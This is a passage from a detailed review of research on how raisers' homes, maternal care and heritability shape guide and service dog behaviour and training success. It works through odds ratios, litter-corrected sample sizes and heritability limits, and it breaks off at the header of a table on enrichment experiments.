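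Besides the usual two C-BARQs, raisers completed a questionnaire about their household and the puppy's experiences shortly before they returned the dog at about 14 months. Serpell and Duffy first looked for aspects of the home that were associated with differences in behaviour or success. They then entered these into statistical models that accounted for breed, and dropped those that did not reach significance. Three remained in the model for success in training, although one was not quite significant.

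| Raiser's report | Adjusted success rate | Odds ratio (confidence interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy never frightened by a person | 0.57 | comparison group | |
| Puppy frightened by a person | 0.37 | 0.446 (0.245–0.812) | 0.008 |
| No other pets | 0.38 | comparison group | |
| Other dogs | 0.49 | 1.525 (1.005–2.315) | 0.047 |
| Other pets but no dogs | 0.54 | 1.884 (1.144–3.103) | 0.013 |
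| Each guide dog puppy the raiser had raised before | | 1.032 (0.999–1.065) | 0.054 |

The published odds ratio of 0.446 means that puppies frightened by a person had less than half the odds of success of the other puppies. Their chance of success was about a third lower, at 37% compared with 57%. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they were 0.37 / 0.63, or 0.59, for the frightened puppies and 0.57 / 0.43, or 1.33, for the others. Dividing 0.59 by 1.33 gives about 0.44, which matches the published ratio apart from rounding.

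The estimate is also imprecise. If the success rate for the other puppies was 57%, the confidence interval puts the rate for frightened puppies between 25% and 52%. The result is also weaker than its p-value suggests, because Serpell and Duffy ran eight models, seven for behaviour and one for success. Among the behaviour results, they marked as significant after correction only those that met a threshold of 0.05 / 8, or about 0.006. None of the results for success meets that threshold, although the one for frightened puppies comes close.

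Puppies from homes with other pets did better, but the benefit may not come from living with other dogs, since homes with a cat or some other animal and no dog had the highest success rate. The gap between 54% and 49% is small enough that it could be due to chance, but it raises the possibility that the kind of household matters more than the pets.

The association between the raiser's experience and success fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The abstract still lists less experienced raisers among the factors associated with worse training outcomes, but the main text describes only a "tendency". The estimated effect is modest. An odds ratio of 1.032 per puppy compounds to about 1.37 over ten puppies, which would increase a 50% chance of success to about 58%.

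Raisers' experience was much more clearly linked to the behaviour they reported at 12 months. After adjustment, 41% of dogs with first-time raisers showed some aggression towards members of the household, compared with 16% of dogs whose raisers had already raised five or more puppies. For sensitivity to being touched, the figures were 73% and 52%. These percentages are high because Serpell and Duffy counted any score above zero, so one mild growl over a food bowl puts a dog in the aggressive group.

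Puppies that had been frightened were more likely to develop related fears. Among those frightened by a person, 29% were fearful of strangers at 12 months, compared with 8% of the others. Among those threatened by an unfamiliar dog, 51% feared other dogs, compared with 40% of the others. Serpell and Duffy infer that young dogs remain sensitive to frightening encounters long after 12 weeks, when the traditional socialization period ends. They also found that German shepherds became more aggressive towards strangers between 6 and 12 months, while other breeds changed little. Temperament is evidently still developing in the raiser's home. But the raisers reported only whether a person had ever frightened the puppy, not when, and Serpell and Duffy acknowledge that the study cannot identify a sensitive period.

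### How much of a dog's behaviour the home explains

A British study gives a better idea of the overall size of these effects. In *Social rearing environment influences dog behavioral development*, Harvey, Craigon and colleagues (2016) asked volunteers raising puppies for Guide Dogs to rate them at 5, 8 and 12 months. They also collected surveys about the homes of 224 of the dogs. Nine of the 11 home features were statistically linked to at least one behaviour score. The two exceptions were attendance at puppy classes and the volunteer's history of owning pet dogs.

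The links were weak. For distractibility, the final model explained 4.4% of the variation between dogs, and its only predictor was the volunteer's previous experience raising guide dog puppies. Each puppy the volunteer had previously raised was associated with a distractibility score about 0.6 points lower on a 100-point scale, so ten puppies would correspond to a difference of only about six points. The models explained 3.0% of the variation in trainability and 8.5% in energy level, the highest figure for any trait. No feature of the home significantly predicted general anxiety, although fearfulness is one of the main reasons guide dogs fail.

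Homes may account for more than 2% to 9% of a dog's behaviour, because eleven survey questions cannot capture a year of daily life, and error in the ratings lowers the share that any model can explain. Harvey and colleagues also studied a single organization that tries to give all its puppies similar exposure and training, which leaves less difference between homes to detect. But a school can select homes only on what it can ask about, and the questions in this survey would not help it much.

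Distractibility scores at 5 and 8 months correlated at 0.66, so puppies that were easily distracted at five months mostly stayed that way. Much of the difference between the dogs had therefore developed by then, whether it came from their genes, the nest or the first three months with a raiser.

The British and American results are consistent on raisers' experience but not on the effect of other dogs in the home. British puppies that lived with other dogs scored 5.7 points higher for energy level, which guide dog schools don't want. At The Seeing Eye, puppies in homes with other dogs were less aggressive towards the household and succeeded more often than those with no animal company. Serpell and Duffy cite two older studies that also conflict. In one, guide dog puppies that grew up with other dogs were less distracted by unfamiliar dogs on walks. In the other, Australian German shepherds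 from homes with a second dog did worse on tests of fearfulness. These findings would give a school little basis for requiring raisers to have a dog.

### What raisers do all day

The composition of a household may matter less than what people in it do with the puppy. Dac Mai and colleagues at La Trobe University in Australia interviewed 17 raisers and staff from 11 organizations in seven countries for *Raising an Assistance Dog Puppy* (Mai, Howell and colleagues, 2020). Raisers said their first puppy was the hard one. They had expected a miniature working dog, did not know what to do when it misbehaved, and worried about making mistakes. With later puppies, they could see problems coming. Mai and colleagues suggest that experience helps by teaching raisers to anticipate trouble and respond sooner.

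Support from the school may partly substitute for experience. In an earlier study that Mai and colleagues summarize, nine first-time raisers at one guide dog school felt poorly prepared and resented the lack of help. They relaxed the school's rules when life with the puppy became difficult. In another study, a researcher gave volunteers no guidance except a request not to punish the puppy physically. Most of the methods they made up for dealing with biting, noise and damage to the house did not work.

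Mai's group also surveyed 231 raisers, mostly in the United States, and reviewed the results in *Application of an Adapted Behaviour Change Wheel to Assistance Dog Puppy Raising* (Mai, Howell and colleagues, 2023). Raisers who thought they put enough time into socialization and training rated their puppies as more trainable and adaptable, and as less anxious, excitable and distractible. The puppy's breed and sex had no significant connection with these ratings. Of the kinds of support raisers could receive, only help from an experienced mentor in the same programme predicted better practices. Having someone to look after the puppy for a few hours or a weekend predicted lower excitability.

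These are useful leads for a school, but they are not evidence that better practices produce better dogs. The same person rated both the practices and the puppy, so someone with a generally positive outlook would rate both highly. The survey also did not follow the puppies to the end of training. Mai and colleagues say that the research does not support conclusions about cause.

### Puppies that shape their own upbringing

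An older puppy has a good deal of influence over how people treat it, which makes studies of raisers' homes hard to interpret. Studies of newborn puppies mostly avoid this problem. The clearest example is a 2014 study of Swedish army dogs by Foyer, Wilsson, Jensen and another colleague. Serpell and Duffy report that, in this study, dogs that had spent more time alone at home during their first year later scored higher for working ability. The dogs' own behavior may have affected how long their foster families left them alone, so the finding is not a good reason to advise families to go out more.

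A puppy's temperament could determine how long it is left alone, rather than the reverse. A family can leave a calm puppy for an afternoon but will hurry home to one that howls or chews the furniture. Harvey and colleagues found a similar association in Britain, where dogs left alone for one to two hours on a weekend day had fewer separation problems than those left for less than an hour. Short absences may teach a puppy to cope, much as Bray suggests a mother's absences do, but a survey of families who chose their own hours can't distinguish the two explanations.

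Raisers have described how puppies affect their own rearing. *Facilitators and Barriers to Assistance Dog Puppy Raisers’ Engagement* (Mai, Howell and colleagues, 2021) draws on monthly interviews with eight first-time raisers. They were less willing to take a puppy out if it barked, jumped up, pulled on the lead or soiled the floor. One had left her puppy in the car while she ran into a shop, because she dreaded an accident in a food aisle. Difficult puppies therefore get less socialization than easy ones, even though it might have helped them.

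The finding about frightened puppies is open to the same objection. A timid puppy is more likely to take fright at a man with an umbrella, and its raiser is more likely to remember the incident, but the puppy is also more likely to fail training even without such a fright. Serpell and Duffy acknowledge that they cannot tell whether frights made the puppies fearful or fearful puppies were more easily frightened. Many of the dogs had C-BARQ scores from six months of age, so they might have partly checked this by testing whether later frights mattered among puppies with similar early scores. That check would not have covered frights in the first few months.

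Experienced raisers' dogs might look better for several reasons. The raisers may have learned from earlier puppies. But as Mai and colleagues point out, people whose first puppy turns out well may also be the ones who volunteer again. A school might also give experienced raisers different puppies, which could help or hurt their results, since staff may reward them with promising puppies or rely on them to take difficult ones. And a person who has raised six puppies may judge ordinary naughtiness less harshly, which would explain why experience had a strong link with raisers' own ratings but only a borderline one with graduation, which the school decides.

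Raisers' ratings are a reasonable guide to which dogs will succeed. A study of 7,696 guide and service dogs, which Bray and colleagues include in their 2021 review of working dogs, found that 27 of 36 C-BARQ measures predicted whether a dog would qualify. However, this does not show whether raisers caused the behavior they rated.

Following the same raisers from their first puppy to their second would separate learning from selection. If raisers learn, their second puppies should do better than their first, whereas if weaker raisers drop out, those who continue should already have done well the first time. Schools could also make more use of comparisons between littermates raised in different homes, which would remove the differences between mothers and nests but not the differences in temperament within a litter. To deal with those, a school has to assign puppies to different upbringings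 at random, and a few have tried it. Guide Dogs for the Blind, for example, randomly divided six litters for a trial of very early socialization that Coile (2018) describes in *New Discoveries*.

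## Why studies disagree on whether more maternal care helps

Puppies with very attentive mothers were more likely to fail guide dog training, while rat pups with attentive mothers grow up calmer. Other dog studies are split. Giovanna Guardini's group at the University of Pisa got both results in two studies that used nearly the same methods.

### Beagles, pets and a survey of owners

In *Influence of morning maternal care on the behavioural responses*, Guardini, Mariti and colleagues (2016) studied 54 beagle puppies from eight litters at a professional breeding centre. Every morning for three weeks, each mother walked in a corridor for about ten minutes, and the researchers filmed her first 15 minutes back with her litter. They marked the puppies with coloured ribbons and shaved patches of fur so they could time how long she touched, nursed and licked each one.

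At eight weeks, each puppy spent three minutes alone in a small pen in an unfamiliar room. Puppies that had received more care explored more (a correlation of 0.55) and scratched, bit or jumped at the fence less (−0.51). They also took longer to yelp, paced less and whined less, though these correlations were only about 0.3 in size. The researchers found no relationship between care and behaviour in another test, in which each puppy spent five minutes in a larger arena with four toys and an unfamiliar woman who ignored it.

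In *Influence of Maternal Care on Behavioural Development of Domestic Dogs*, the group repeated the procedure with 72 puppies from 12 litters living in homes. They expected the isolation test to turn out as it had with the beagles, but puppies that had received more care howled more and stood rather than lay down. In the arena, these puppies whined more, stayed near the fence and played less, but they also approached the stranger more and paid her more attention.

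This outcome is not clearly worse. Guardini's group think these puppies had a stronger bond with their mothers and looked to the stranger for comfort, which could help a puppy about to move in with people. The signs of stress are also inconsistent. The group count yawning as a sign of stress, but puppies that received more care yawned more in the arena and less in the isolation test.

Tiira and Lohi (2015), in *Early Life Experiences and Exercise Associate with Canine Anxieties*, surveyed the owners of about 3,260 Finnish family dogs and asked how well each dog's mother had cared for her puppies. The answers ranged from extremely good care to none, which meant the puppies were raised by a surrogate mother or bottle-fed. Owners of fearful dogs reported poorer maternal care.

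Most owners had seen little of this care themselves. Some asked the breeder, and others relied on what they saw when they visited the litter. An owner with a nervous dog may also be more likely to believe that its mother neglected it.

| Dogs | First weeks | Sample | Age at test | Outcome measured | Result of more care | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagles | Breeding centre, few people | 54 puppies, 8 litters | 8 weeks | Behaviour alone and with a stranger | Calmer alone, no difference with a stranger | Guardini and colleagues |
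| Pets of several breeds | Homes | 72 puppies, 12 litters | 8 weeks | Behaviour alone and with a stranger | More distress, more interest in the stranger | *Influence of Maternal Care on Behavioural Development of Domestic Dogs* |
| Finnish family dogs | Mostly homes | About 3,260 dogs | 6 months to 15 years | Fear reported by owners | Less fear | Tiira and Lohi |
| Guide dogs | School breeding station | 98 puppies, about 21 litters | 14–17 months, then end of training | Temperament and graduation | More anxiety, more failures | Bray and colleagues |
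| Army German shepherds | Army kennel | 94 puppies, 22 litters | 15–18 months | Army temperament test | More engagement and aggression, same confidence | Foyer and colleagues |

The Finnish result is less clear than it looks in the table. Many fearful dogs also feared loud noises or had separation anxiety. When Tiira and Lohi looked only at dogs with neither of these problems, fearful dogs no longer differed from the others in maternal care, although they still differed in early socialization. Maternal care was clearly linked with having all three problems at once, but the statistical model behind that finding fitted the data poorly.

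Some Finnish breeders take a female into their own home to give birth. In the survey, owners rated these mothers as less caring than mothers that gave birth where they normally lived, yet the moved mothers' puppies grew up less fearful. Tiira and Lohi suggest that the move may have mildly stressed the mothers in a way that benefited their puppies. But they didn't adjust for other possible differences between the two groups, such as breed.

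### Whether there is a best amount of care

Bray's idea that puppies benefit from small challenges could reconcile some of these results. The Finnish survey, unlike the guide dog study, includes mothers that rejected their litters, so the survey might show the harm of too little care and the guide dog study the harm of too much.

This is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. Tiira and Lohi's model assumes that each step up the scale of care has the same effect, so it could not detect a point beyond which more care makes things worse. The analyses of the beagles, the home-raised puppies and the army dogs also test for straight-line relationships.

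The army dogs provide a rough check on whether the typical Seeing Eye mother was already near the point where more care does harm. Foyer and colleagues report that the more attentive half of the army mothers spent 37.0 units of time in the nest box and the less attentive half 27.6. They do not name the unit, but it is presumably hours out of the 48 they scored, which would be 77% and 58%. Bray recalls in her Functional Breeding interview that the typical Seeing Eye mother was in the pool for about 55% of the footage, with a range from roughly 20% to 90%. The army mothers therefore seem to have spent at least as much time with their puppies. If the typical Seeing Eye mother was near that point, extra care should have harmed the army dogs too.

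More maternal care may also have harmed the Swedish dogs, depending on whether their increased aggression counts as harm. But Foyer and colleagues found no loss of confidence, which would have been the closest match to the anxiety seen in the guide dogs. The studies are only roughly comparable, because the Swedish recordings include nights, when a mother may just be asleep beside her litter.

### Whether care matters more in a bare kennel

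Guardini's group suggest that the effect of care depends on the surroundings. The beagles had met only a few caregivers and seen little outside their kennel. Puppies raised in a home see and hear much more, so they may find an empty pen or a few toys less interesting. They were also used to people and could treat a stranger as a possible source of comfort. The beagles may have found the stranger alarming, which could explain why care made no difference in the arena.

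The comparison behind this idea is good because the same group gave both sets of puppies the same tests at the same age and timed the same four maternal behaviours. But the home litters also differed from the beagles in breed, and included boxers, Belgian shepherds, a border collie litter and a dachshund litter. The group had expected the isolation results to match, so it came up with this part of the explanation after seeing the data.

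It also explains a weaker effect better than a reversed one. If a busy home supplies some of what a mother would otherwise provide, extra care should make less difference there, but it should not make puppies howl more. The group's explanation is that well-mothered puppies protest more because they are more attached. That may be right, but then the test partly measured how much an eight-week-old misses its mother. The same explanation could not account for the anxiety of the guide dogs, which had left their mothers about a year earlier.

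Tiira and Lohi's results are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Their dogs were family pets too, yet those that had received better care tended to be less fearful. A simple division between kennels and homes does not account for the results, though the surroundings may well matter.

### What each group counts as care

All the groups that filmed mothers reduced their measurements to a single score, but the scores measure different things. Licking, which rat researchers consider central, is the clearest example. A mother's licking correlated with her overall score at 0.90 among the army dogs and 0.72 at The Seeing Eye. In the study of home-raised puppies, the published weights imply a correlation of about −0.07 for licking the puppy's body, so a puppy could receive a high score without being licked much there. That group timed licking of the anogenital area separately, and it did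 contribute to the score.

The studies also scored care in large litters differently. The Seeing Eye and Swedish researchers divided the mother's time by litter size, which understates how much care each puppy receives in a large litter, because a mother can nurse six puppies at once. Guardini's group avoided this by timing each puppy separately. But they could not examine the effect of litter size among the home-raised puppies, because they had few litters and most were similar in size.

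The time of filming may also matter. A fifteen-minute recording made after a mother returns from a walk might measure how eagerly she greets her litter more than how much care she gives over a day. The Swedish recordings, which cover whole days and nights, give the best estimate of total care.

These differences could explain why different research groups got conflicting results. They do less to explain why Guardini's two studies conflict, since both used the same filming schedule and the same four behaviours. However, Guardini's group calculated the weights separately for each set of puppies, so the two scores may not be identical.

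Studies also disagree when they use a cruder measure of maternal care, the age at which a puppy leaves its mother. Guardini and colleagues cite a study in which puppies that left at 30 to 40 days seemed more prone to fear and anxiety problems than those that stayed for 60 days. But in the Finnish survey, dogs with all three problems had left their mothers later than dogs with none.

### How much could be chance

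Littermates resemble one another, so counting puppies overstates the effective size of these studies. The guide dog study followed 98 puppies, with an average of about 4.7 per litter. The standard correction for litters, with the same illustrative correlation between littermates (r = 0.3), gives an effective sample of 98 / (1 + 3.7 × 0.3), or about 47. The effective sample would be 72 if r were 0.1 and 35 if r were 0.5.

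The table applies the same calculation to the two Guardini studies and the larger Canine Companions project. The last column gives the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, given that effective sample size.

| Study | Puppies | Litters | Effective sample at r = 0.3 | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagles | 54 | 8 | 20 | 0.44 |
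| Home-raised puppies | 72 | 12 | 29 | 0.37 |
| Guide dogs | 98 | about 21 | 47 | 0.29 |
| Canine Companions | 240 | 60 | 126 | 0.18 |

By this standard, the beagles' correlations for exploring and for attacking the fence remain significant. Those for yelping, pacing and whining were significant only when the researchers counted every puppy separately. If care had no effect, an analysis that treated 54 puppies as independent when they provided only as much information as 20 independent ones would find a "significant" correlation about a quarter of the time, instead of 5%.

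The formula somewhat understates how much information the Guardini studies provide, because it assumes that littermates all have the same care score. That was true at The Seeing Eye but not in the Guardini studies. The more a mother's care varies within her litter, the more information each extra puppy adds. The understatement may be small, though, because Foyer and colleagues cite earlier research that found little variation in care within dog litters.

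Small studies can also get the direction of an effect wrong. If the true correlation between care and calmness is 0.2, a study with an effective sample of 20 would find a negative correlation about one time in five, and a study with 47 about one time in eleven. Studies of this size would therefore sometimes disagree even if care had the same modest effect on every dog.

Chance cannot explain all of the results. For the home-raised puppies in the arena, the published p-value is about eight in a billion. But it comes from a model that relates 30 measures of behaviour to the care score, and the 12 litters represented eight breeds and a cross. If boxer mothers were more attentive and boxer puppies whined more, for example, the model could show a strong relationship that has little to do with care. The researchers tested the model's predictions on held-back data, but they do not mention holding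 back whole litters. If they didn't, the predictions could have relied on behaviour that identified a puppy's litter. The pattern in those puppies is probably real, but 12 litters are too few to show that care caused it.

Small samples and failure to account for litters are the most convincing explanation for much of the disagreement. Differences in surroundings and measurements may also contribute, but it would take larger studies to find out how much.

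### Two larger studies

The Canine Companions project could help resolve the disagreement. In a set of slides, the organization's director of canine health and research describes a plan to film 60 mothers for three weeks after birth, then test four puppies from each litter at eight weeks (Kennedy, in *Maternal Style*). Testing only four per litter is efficient because, if the litters averaged seven, testing all 420 puppies instead of 240 would raise the effective sample only from 126 to 150.

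Some of the puppies grew up in volunteers' homes and others at a centre staffed day and night. This is a fairer comparison of surroundings than the one between beagles and assorted pets, because all the dogs belong to one programme. In the preliminary results, only a few traits differed between the two settings. However, this compares the average puppy in each setting, so it does not test whether a mother's care has a different effect in a home than in a centre, as Guardini's explanation predicts. A well-staffed centre is also a much richer environment than the beagles' kennel.

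According to the AKC Canine Health Foundation, the researchers also planned to examine whether a mother's temperament and hormones predict how she treats her puppies. That could help establish whether attentive mothers are simply anxious, but the results on maternal style still appear to be unpublished.

*Effects of dam fear and stress on metrics of puppy welfare*, a newer and still larger study by Romaniuk, Barnard and colleagues (2025), measured mothers' fear and stress rather than their care. The researchers tested 90 mothers at American commercial breeding kennels six weeks before they gave birth, then tested them again, along with 390 puppies, four and eight weeks after the birth. Mothers that spent longer exploring when left alone had puppies that did too, and the same was true of staying still.

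The hormone results are mixed. Eight weeks after the birth, mothers with higher levels of stress hormones in their faeces had puppies with higher levels too. But mothers with more cortisol in their hair six weeks before the birth had puppies with lower levels at eight weeks. These puppies were also lighter at birth. The abstract reports that they gained less weight each week and describes this as significant, but it gives a p-value of 0.739, so either the description or the number is wrong.

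The study therefore only partly supports the idea that a stressed mother produces stressed puppies. The similarity at eight weeks could arise because mother and puppies live in the same kennel and hear the same noise. The similarity in exploring could have the same cause, or the puppies could have learned or inherited the behavior from their mothers.

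## The case that inheritance explains the link, and the experiments that test it

A mother dog gives her puppies half of their genes as well as most of their early care. Attentive mothers may stay close to their litters because they are anxious, and their puppies may inherit that anxiety. If so, the puppies would have failed guide training just as often if another mother had raised them, and a school would gain nothing by getting mothers to be less attentive. To test this, researchers have to vary puppies' upbringing independently of their genes. Several have done so by changing what people do with young puppies, but no one has yet run the direct test in dogs, which is to swap puppies between mothers.

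### Anxious mothers, anxious puppies

Inheritance would account for some findings that are hard to explain if the care itself matters. Rat pups that are licked more grow up calmer, even when a foster mother raises them, whereas guide dog puppies with attentive mothers tended to be more anxious. If the time a mother dog spends with her litter mainly reflects her temperament, these results don't conflict. Bray and colleagues found that attentive mothers tended to have more cortisol in their saliva, which fits this explanation. Inheritance would also explain why three weeks of mothering are still linked to a dog's behavior after a year in a volunteer's home, since a dog keeps its genes for life.

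The inheritance explanation has two problems. First, The Seeing Eye chooses its breeding mothers partly for their behaviour, so very anxious females should be rare among them, which leaves less inherited anxiety to pass on. Second, according to *Effects of maternal investment, temperament, and cognition on guide dog success*, puppies were more likely to succeed if their mother's nursing style demanded more effort from them. It is not obvious why genes that make a mother stand up to nurse should also make a good guide dog. Perhaps confident mothers are more willing to get up and leave, but that is a guess.

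### What littermates have in common

Two littermates with the same parents share, on average, half of the additive genetic variation in a trait, because each parent passes on a random half of its genes. They also share the womb, the milk, the nest, the staff, the season and the mother's care. Leaving aside a usually small contribution from interactions between gene variants, the correlation between littermates is

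r = ½h² + c²

where h² is the heritability and c² is the share of all variation that comes from the litter's common environment.

Suppose that littermates' fearfulness correlates at 0.3, the illustrative figure in the earlier sample-size calculations. If the heritability of fearfulness is 0.2, genes contribute ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 and the common environment contributes the other 0.2, so a third of the correlation is genetic. If the heritability is 0.6, genes account for all of it. A researcher who compares litters observes only this correlation, so they cannot separate the genetic and environmental contributions.

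Filming the mothers does not solve this problem, because Foyer and colleagues, like the Seeing Eye researchers, gave every puppy in a litter the same care score. The scores therefore varied only between litters, as did the parents, the womb and the nest. Adjusting statistically for litter can't show which of these factors made one litter different from another.

In *Breed, sex, and litter effects in 2-month old puppies' behaviour*, a puppy's litter accounted for 18% to 27% of the variation in each group of behaviours, compared with 6% to 12% for its breed. Either inheritance or mothering could explain the differences between litters.

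However, genetics limits how strong a purely inherited link can be. Even if exactly the same genes make a mother attentive and make a dog unsuitable as a guide, she passes on only half of them. If the two traits are equally heritable, the correlation between her style and her puppy's unsuitability is therefore at most half the heritability. (The general limit is ½ × r_g × √(h²_style × h²_puppy), where r_g is the genetic correlation between the two traits. It is higher if a school mates dogs of similar temperament, or if breeds differ in both traits.) The table converts this limit into release rates, assuming that 30% of all dogs fail and dividing the mothers into a less attentive and a more attentive half.

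| Heritability of both traits | Highest correlation from genes alone | Release rate, less attentive half | Release rate, more attentive half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 27% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 24% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 20% | 40% |

Chastant gives an odds ratio of 4.62 for release among guide dog puppies whose mothers were highly attentive. If that compares two equal halves of the sample, about 45% of those puppies were released, against 15% of the others. Taken at face value, this gap is too wide for inheritance from the mother to explain by itself, even at a heritability of 0.7.

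The published correlation probably should not be taken at face value, because it rests on about twenty litters. If the true correlation were only 0.1, a study with an effective sample of 47 would find a significant association in the right direction about one time in ten, and its estimate would then be at least 0.29, nearly three times too high. With some luck, either inheritance or a modest effect of care could therefore have produced the published result.

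### How heritable a guide dog's behaviour is

*Genomic information increases prediction accuracy of behavior traits of Labrador Retrievers* (Riser, Russenberger and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant heritability estimates. Trained staff at two guide dog schools, one in New York and one in New South Wales, scored Labradors on a five-point scale shortly before formal training. (The abstract gives the number of dogs as 4,841, but the methods section gives 11,381.) Across 17 traits, heritability ranged from 0.08 for pulling away from a familiar person's hand to 0.21 for poor manners with people, so the value of 0.2 in the worked example is near the top of the range. Riser and colleagues suggest that years of selection may have reduced the genetic variation. Most dogs also scored near the good end of the scale, which left little variation to explain.

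MacLean and Bray (2019), in *Ontogeny and Heritability of Cognitive and Behavioral Traits Linked to Success*, found much higher figures at Canine Companions. Among 168 puppies tested at about nine weeks of age, genetic differences accounted for more than 70% of the variation in how they reacted to a sudden noise or appearance, to an object looming towards them, and to being alone with something unfamiliar. In young adults, the time a dog took to solve a multistep puzzle had a heritability of 0.55, though this fell to 0.31 in a larger sample of 323 adults. The inheritance explanation requires this trait to be heritable, because slowness on a multistep puzzle was one predictor of failure at The Seeing Eye.

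MacLean and Bray attribute their high heritability figures for temperament to detailed scoring from video. This is reasonable, since careless ratings add noise and lower heritability. But their figures may also include some effects of the shared nest. They estimated genetic variance from a pedigree of more than 20,000 dogs, and the description of their model includes no separate term for the litter. In the worked example, treating the whole littermate correlation of 0.3 as genetic would mean doubling it, which gives a heritability of 0.6 when the true value was 0.2. A deep pedigree reduces this error because it also contains half-siblings and cousins from other nests, but it may not eliminate the error. Riser and colleagues' model has no litter term either, so even their low estimates could be somewhat too high.

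High heritability at nine weeks does not mean that a puppy's character is fixed by then. MacLean and Bray tested the same dogs again at about 18 months, after volunteers across the western United States had raised them. On 16 measures, the correlations between puppy and adult scores ranged from −0.07 to 0.18 and averaged 0.06. The researchers had not yet scored adult temperament, so this comparison leaves out the highly heritable startle reactions. The low correlations could reflect the dogs' lives with their raisers, noisy tests, or genes that only begin to matter later.

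Emily Bray, Evan MacLean and their colleagues later tested 375 Canine Companions puppies at about eight weeks. In one task, a person pointed at one of two cups, and the puppy had to choose the one with food under it. In another, a person spoke to the puppy in baby talk, and the researchers timed how long it looked at the speaker. The puppies followed gestures better than chance from the first trial and did not improve with repetition. According to the University of Arizona, genetics explained more than 40% of the variation in following a point. The figure for looking at the speaker was similar. Bray told Smithsonian Magazine that these abilities are about as heritable as human intelligence.

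MacLean would like to use such findings to identify promising litters before they are born, which he calls "a long way down the road" in *Puppies are wired to communicate with people, study shows* (2021). These predictions would also have limited accuracy, because the parents' average genetic merit accounts for only half of the additive variance. The other half arises among littermates, depending on which genes each puppy receives. If success as a service dog had a heritability of 0.4, a breeder who knew both parents' merit perfectly could predict only 20% of the variation in success.

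In *Is dogs’ heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, Cimarelli and Range (2022) accept that the two behaviours are heritable but doubt that they measure a special sensitivity to people. The other three measures in the puppy study had heritabilities below 20%. The pointing finger stayed close to the correct cup until the puppy chose, so a puppy could succeed by heading for the finger. The pointing task also always followed a very similar one, which would have favoured puppies that could concentrate for longer. Cimarelli and Range suggest that the inherited trait may be attentiveness or boldness. They also dispute that the puppies were inexperienced. The university says the puppies had little one-to-one contact with people, but breeders were asked to start early stimulation exercises on the fifth day, and the puppies saw people daily.

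A guide dog school might be more pleased to learn that attentiveness or boldness is heritable than that pointing is. But the study did not examine whether anxious mothers have anxious puppies or which puppies graduated, so it supports the inheritance explanation only in general.

Breeding records could test that explanation more directly. Half-siblings share a quarter of the additive genetic variance whichever parent they have in common, but only those with the same mother also share her womb and her way of raising a litter. If they are more alike than half-siblings with the same father, mothers contribute something beyond the genes they pass on. Schelling (2019) cites research that separates these influences for birth weight, where the heritability due to a puppy's own genes was 0.14 to 0.17 in German shepherds and 0.26 to 0.36 in Labradors. Riser and colleagues' records, which cover the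 offspring of 1,183 fathers and 2,042 mothers, look large enough to try the same with behaviour. This would show whether there is a maternal effect, but not whether it arises before or after birth.

### Puppies raised on a university campus

If genes largely determine how a puppy develops, an unusually rich upbringing should make little difference. The Puppy Kindergarten at Duke University, which raises Canine Companions puppies, offers some evidence. The American Kennel Club reports that the project enrolled 101 puppies, with 52 raised on campus and the rest in volunteers' homes. The campus puppies met hundreds of people, far more than a family dog normally would, according to Duke Today's *Inside the Minds of Puppies*.

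Salomons, Ferrans and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal evidence for the emergence of multiple intelligences in assistance dog puppies*, report a slightly larger total of 113 puppies. They tested 91 every two weeks from about 8 to 20 weeks of age, and the other 22 only once, to measure the effect of repeated testing. The tests covered abilities such as memory, self-control and understanding gestures. These abilities appeared at different ages, and nine of the ten had developed by 16 weeks. The style of rearing had no detectable effect on this pattern, even though one group spent three months among crowds. Repeated testing did affect how puppies performed on some tasks.

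Duke Today takes this as a sign of a "biological blueprint" for developing these skills. That may be right, but the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. Neither the abstract nor the popular accounts describe random assignment, so the campus puppies may have differed from the others at the start. With 91 puppies divided roughly in half, the study could also easily have missed benefits smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations.

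The published results compare the cognition of puppies raised on campus and in homes, but not their graduation rates. When Duke Today interviewed Salomons, she was still analysing which early behaviours predict success as a service dog. About half of service dogs pass their final evaluations. Vanessa Woods, one of the project's leaders, told the AKC that some puppies she had expected to fail became excellent service dogs, and some that looked certain to succeed did not.

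The result is a reason to doubt that a school would get more capable puppies by introducing them to hundreds of strangers, but it doesn't suggest that puppies can do without people. Both groups came from the same breeding programme, and from eight weeks onwards both lived with people who gave them a good deal of attention, unlike the puppies in Freedman, King and Elliot's experiment that grew up in fields without human contact. Those puppies also suffered mainly from fear of people, which memory games and self-control tests might not reveal.

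### Experiments that change the first weeks

The strongest experiments on rearing split each litter, so that the treated and untreated puppies have the same parents, womb, mother and nest.

*Optimising Puppy Socialisation* (Stolzlechner, Bonorand and Riemer, 2022) reviews two radio experiments that show what can go wrong otherwise. In one, German shepherd puppies from three litters heard the radio for 20 minutes three times a day, and at seven weeks they reacted better to sudden noises than puppies from eight other litters. With only three treated litters, one or two calm families could have produced that result. The other experiment played music, talk and noises such as sirens to 21 future police dogs and found no improvement in their reactions to loud noise.

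Early handling has large short-term effects. In *Effects of postnatal handling on the ontogenesis of canine behaviour* (Sighieri, Martelli and colleagues, 2006), handled puppies that spent time alone at two months explored for an average of 120 seconds, against 64 seconds for the others. They also waited twice as long before their first yelp. *Effects of Early Gentling and Early Environment on Emotional Development of Puppies* (Gazzano, Mariti and colleagues, 2008) compared handled and unhandled puppies in each of two rearing environments. Handled puppies explored for 119 seconds against 65 in one environment, and 97 against 57 in the other. If the published margins are standard deviations, these differences are about 1.5 and 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for behaviour.

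The handling may have worked by changing how the mother treated her puppies. Handled rat pups get extra licking from their mother afterwards, and if handled puppies do too, these experiments would be evidence for maternal care as much as for human touch. The experiments also measured young puppies, and a puppy that is calmer at two months may not become a calmer guide dog.

Three other experiments tried broader kinds of enrichment. In *Improving Puppy Behavior Using a New Standardized Socialization Program*, Vaterlaws-Whiteside and Hartmann (2017) worked with future guide dogs, probably in the six-litter trial that Coile describes. Stolzlechner and colleagues visited small breeders in eastern Austria. In *Gestational enrichment of commercial breeding dams (Canis familiaris) influences offspring behaviour*, Baqueiro-Espinosa, McEvoy and Donnelly (2025) began the enrichment before the puppies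 were born.

| Experiment | Treatment | Dogs and assignment | Last follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
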